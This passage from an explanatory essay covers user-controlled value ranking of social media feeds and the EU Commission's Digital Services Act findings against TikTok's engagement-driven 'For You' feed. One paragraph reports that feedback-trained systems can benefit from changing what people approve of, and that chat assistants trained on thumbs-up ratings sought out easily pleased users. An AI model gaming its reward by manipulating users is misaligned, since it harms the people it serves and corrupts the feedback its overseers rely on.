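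This formula is the same kind as X's, but its terms describe what a post expresses instead of what the user will do, and the user sets the weights. The ratings seem reasonably good. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, the model's average error was 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for one person's ratings measured against the other people's.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one that put posts expressing a particular value first. They correctly identified the second in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyone who had to pick out posts about protecting nature succeeded, but the rate was 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity" (not upsetting other people). In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. The feeds became harder to recognise as people combined more values, although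 this effect levelled off. The order of posts in these feeds had almost no relation to X's ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order.

These results show that people can tell the weights changed their feed, but not that they like the new feed better or would choose the same weights a month later. A post can also express a value without serving it. A furious post about injustice to refugees may score highly for equality and still leave a reader angrier than she wanted to be. The system also only reorders posts that X has already selected, so it can't show her more posts about nature if X selected none.

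Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that a platform or government could use such a system to impose its values on everyone. Engagement ranking carries a milder version of this risk, because it favours some values without anybody having to defend the choice. Letting users set the weights is the best protection. People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where researchers chose what to promote.

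Rewarding stated wishes does not alone remove the incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues point out that any system trained on human feedback could do better by altering what humans approve of, and the chat assistants trained on thumbs-up ratings sought out people who approved too easily. CTRL-Rec is safer than a survey score in one respect, because its estimate of $v$ comes from judgements made in advance and does not reward the system for what the user asks next. But platforms usually choose weights like $w_{\text{control}}$ by A/B tests. If a company picks the value that produces the most viewing, engagement determines how much users' wishes count.

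### The European Commission and TikTok

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, lets regulators demand such changes. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In 2026, the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the law.

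The first set of findings came on 6 February. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. The Commission said TikTok should disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. An AFP report on SpaceDaily noted that the breaks should also apply at night. The second set of findings, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

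The third, on 6 November, was about the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the finding EU regulators' first direct challenge to the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform.

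Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because their concern was repetition. One video about what somebody eats in a day is harmless, but hundreds in a row may not be. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time.

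TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company has the right to examine and challenge the Commission's evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

TikTok's evidence for its safeguards is thin, as Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In its 2025 risk report, the company accepts that repeated viewing of permitted videos can harm people's well-being. It rates the risk from a broad category of "online engagement" as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. But it supports the lower rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion concerns videos that TikTok allows, so removals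 are not evidence of whether it works. The report also doesn't state how many similar videos in a row TikTok considers too many.

TikTok may have better data than this. Martin mentions an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. A comparison with that group could show whether the changes reduced repetition. But a company should have to justify the harm such a test can do to people. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The order of events does not establish what caused his death, but it is a strong reason not to withhold such safeguards from children for a test.

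The Commission's approach has an advantage over the path-specific objective because it covers side effects. The Commission needs to show that TikTok's feed creates a risk and that the safeguards don't work, but it doesn't need to prove that the system makes people sad as a means of getting more views. Officials said they had enough information without the exact algorithm.

Rewarding the system for following users' stated wishes instead of for viewing time is less convincing as a complete remedy. A teenager who is unhappy about her weight may ask for diet videos, and a feed that followed her request would show her the same stream of them. Limiting repetition would protect her better. The remedy is more promising for users who want to escape a topic, provided that TikTok keeps following their requests after the first few days.

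### Business cost and paternalism

The law firm Slaughter and May asks in a briefing on the February findings whether the Commission may force a platform to redesign itself if the first effect could be to "shatter its value" to creators and advertisers. Evidence is mixed on how much engagement a redesign would lose. Carroll and colleagues' penalty cut engagement by 30% in a simulation designed to reward manipulation. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed average use of each platform by less than half a minute a day, in a test limited to desktop browsers. Neither study tested a short-video feed that had to stop relying on viewing time, and such a feed could well lose more engagement.

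Some of that loss would be income from viewing that users regret, and protecting it is a poor reason to leave a feed alone. But the change would also hurt creators whose audiences find them through the feed, and users who never had a problem with it. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) accepts that competitiveness is a legitimate concern but argues that EU regulation rests on rights as well as economic efficiency. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* notes that the EU's actions against large technology companies have also drawn accusations of censorship from the US government and threats of tariffs.

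The charge of paternalism, that officials are deciding how much legal content adults should watch, fits some of the Commission's requests better than others. A feed that follows a user's own instructions gives her more say, so it is odd to call it paternalistic. The charge is stronger against disabling infinite scroll for everyone, because that takes away a feature many people find convenient. In the screen-time experiment described earlier, most participants chose binding limits for themselves, which suggests that many adults would welcome help. Some did not, and a limit that is on by default but easy to turn off would respect both groups. TikTok would have to make the setting effective without nagging people to turn it off.

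The case for firm rules is stronger for children, since adults already make many choices for them. In September, the Commission introduced the proposed KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. For adults, Isola expects help from a forthcoming Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to offer effective ways to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

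Whether any of this changes TikTok's feed depends on enforcement. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November findings as the fifth preliminary set against TikTok in these proceedings and criticizes the lack of far-reaching consequences for the company so far. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok did settle one earlier set of findings, from May 2025, by making binding commitments to publish the advertisements it shows. Outsiders can check a public archive of advertisements fairly easily, but to check whether a feed still leads people into rabbit holes, they would need to track what it shows the same users over weeks, including users who have asked it to stop.
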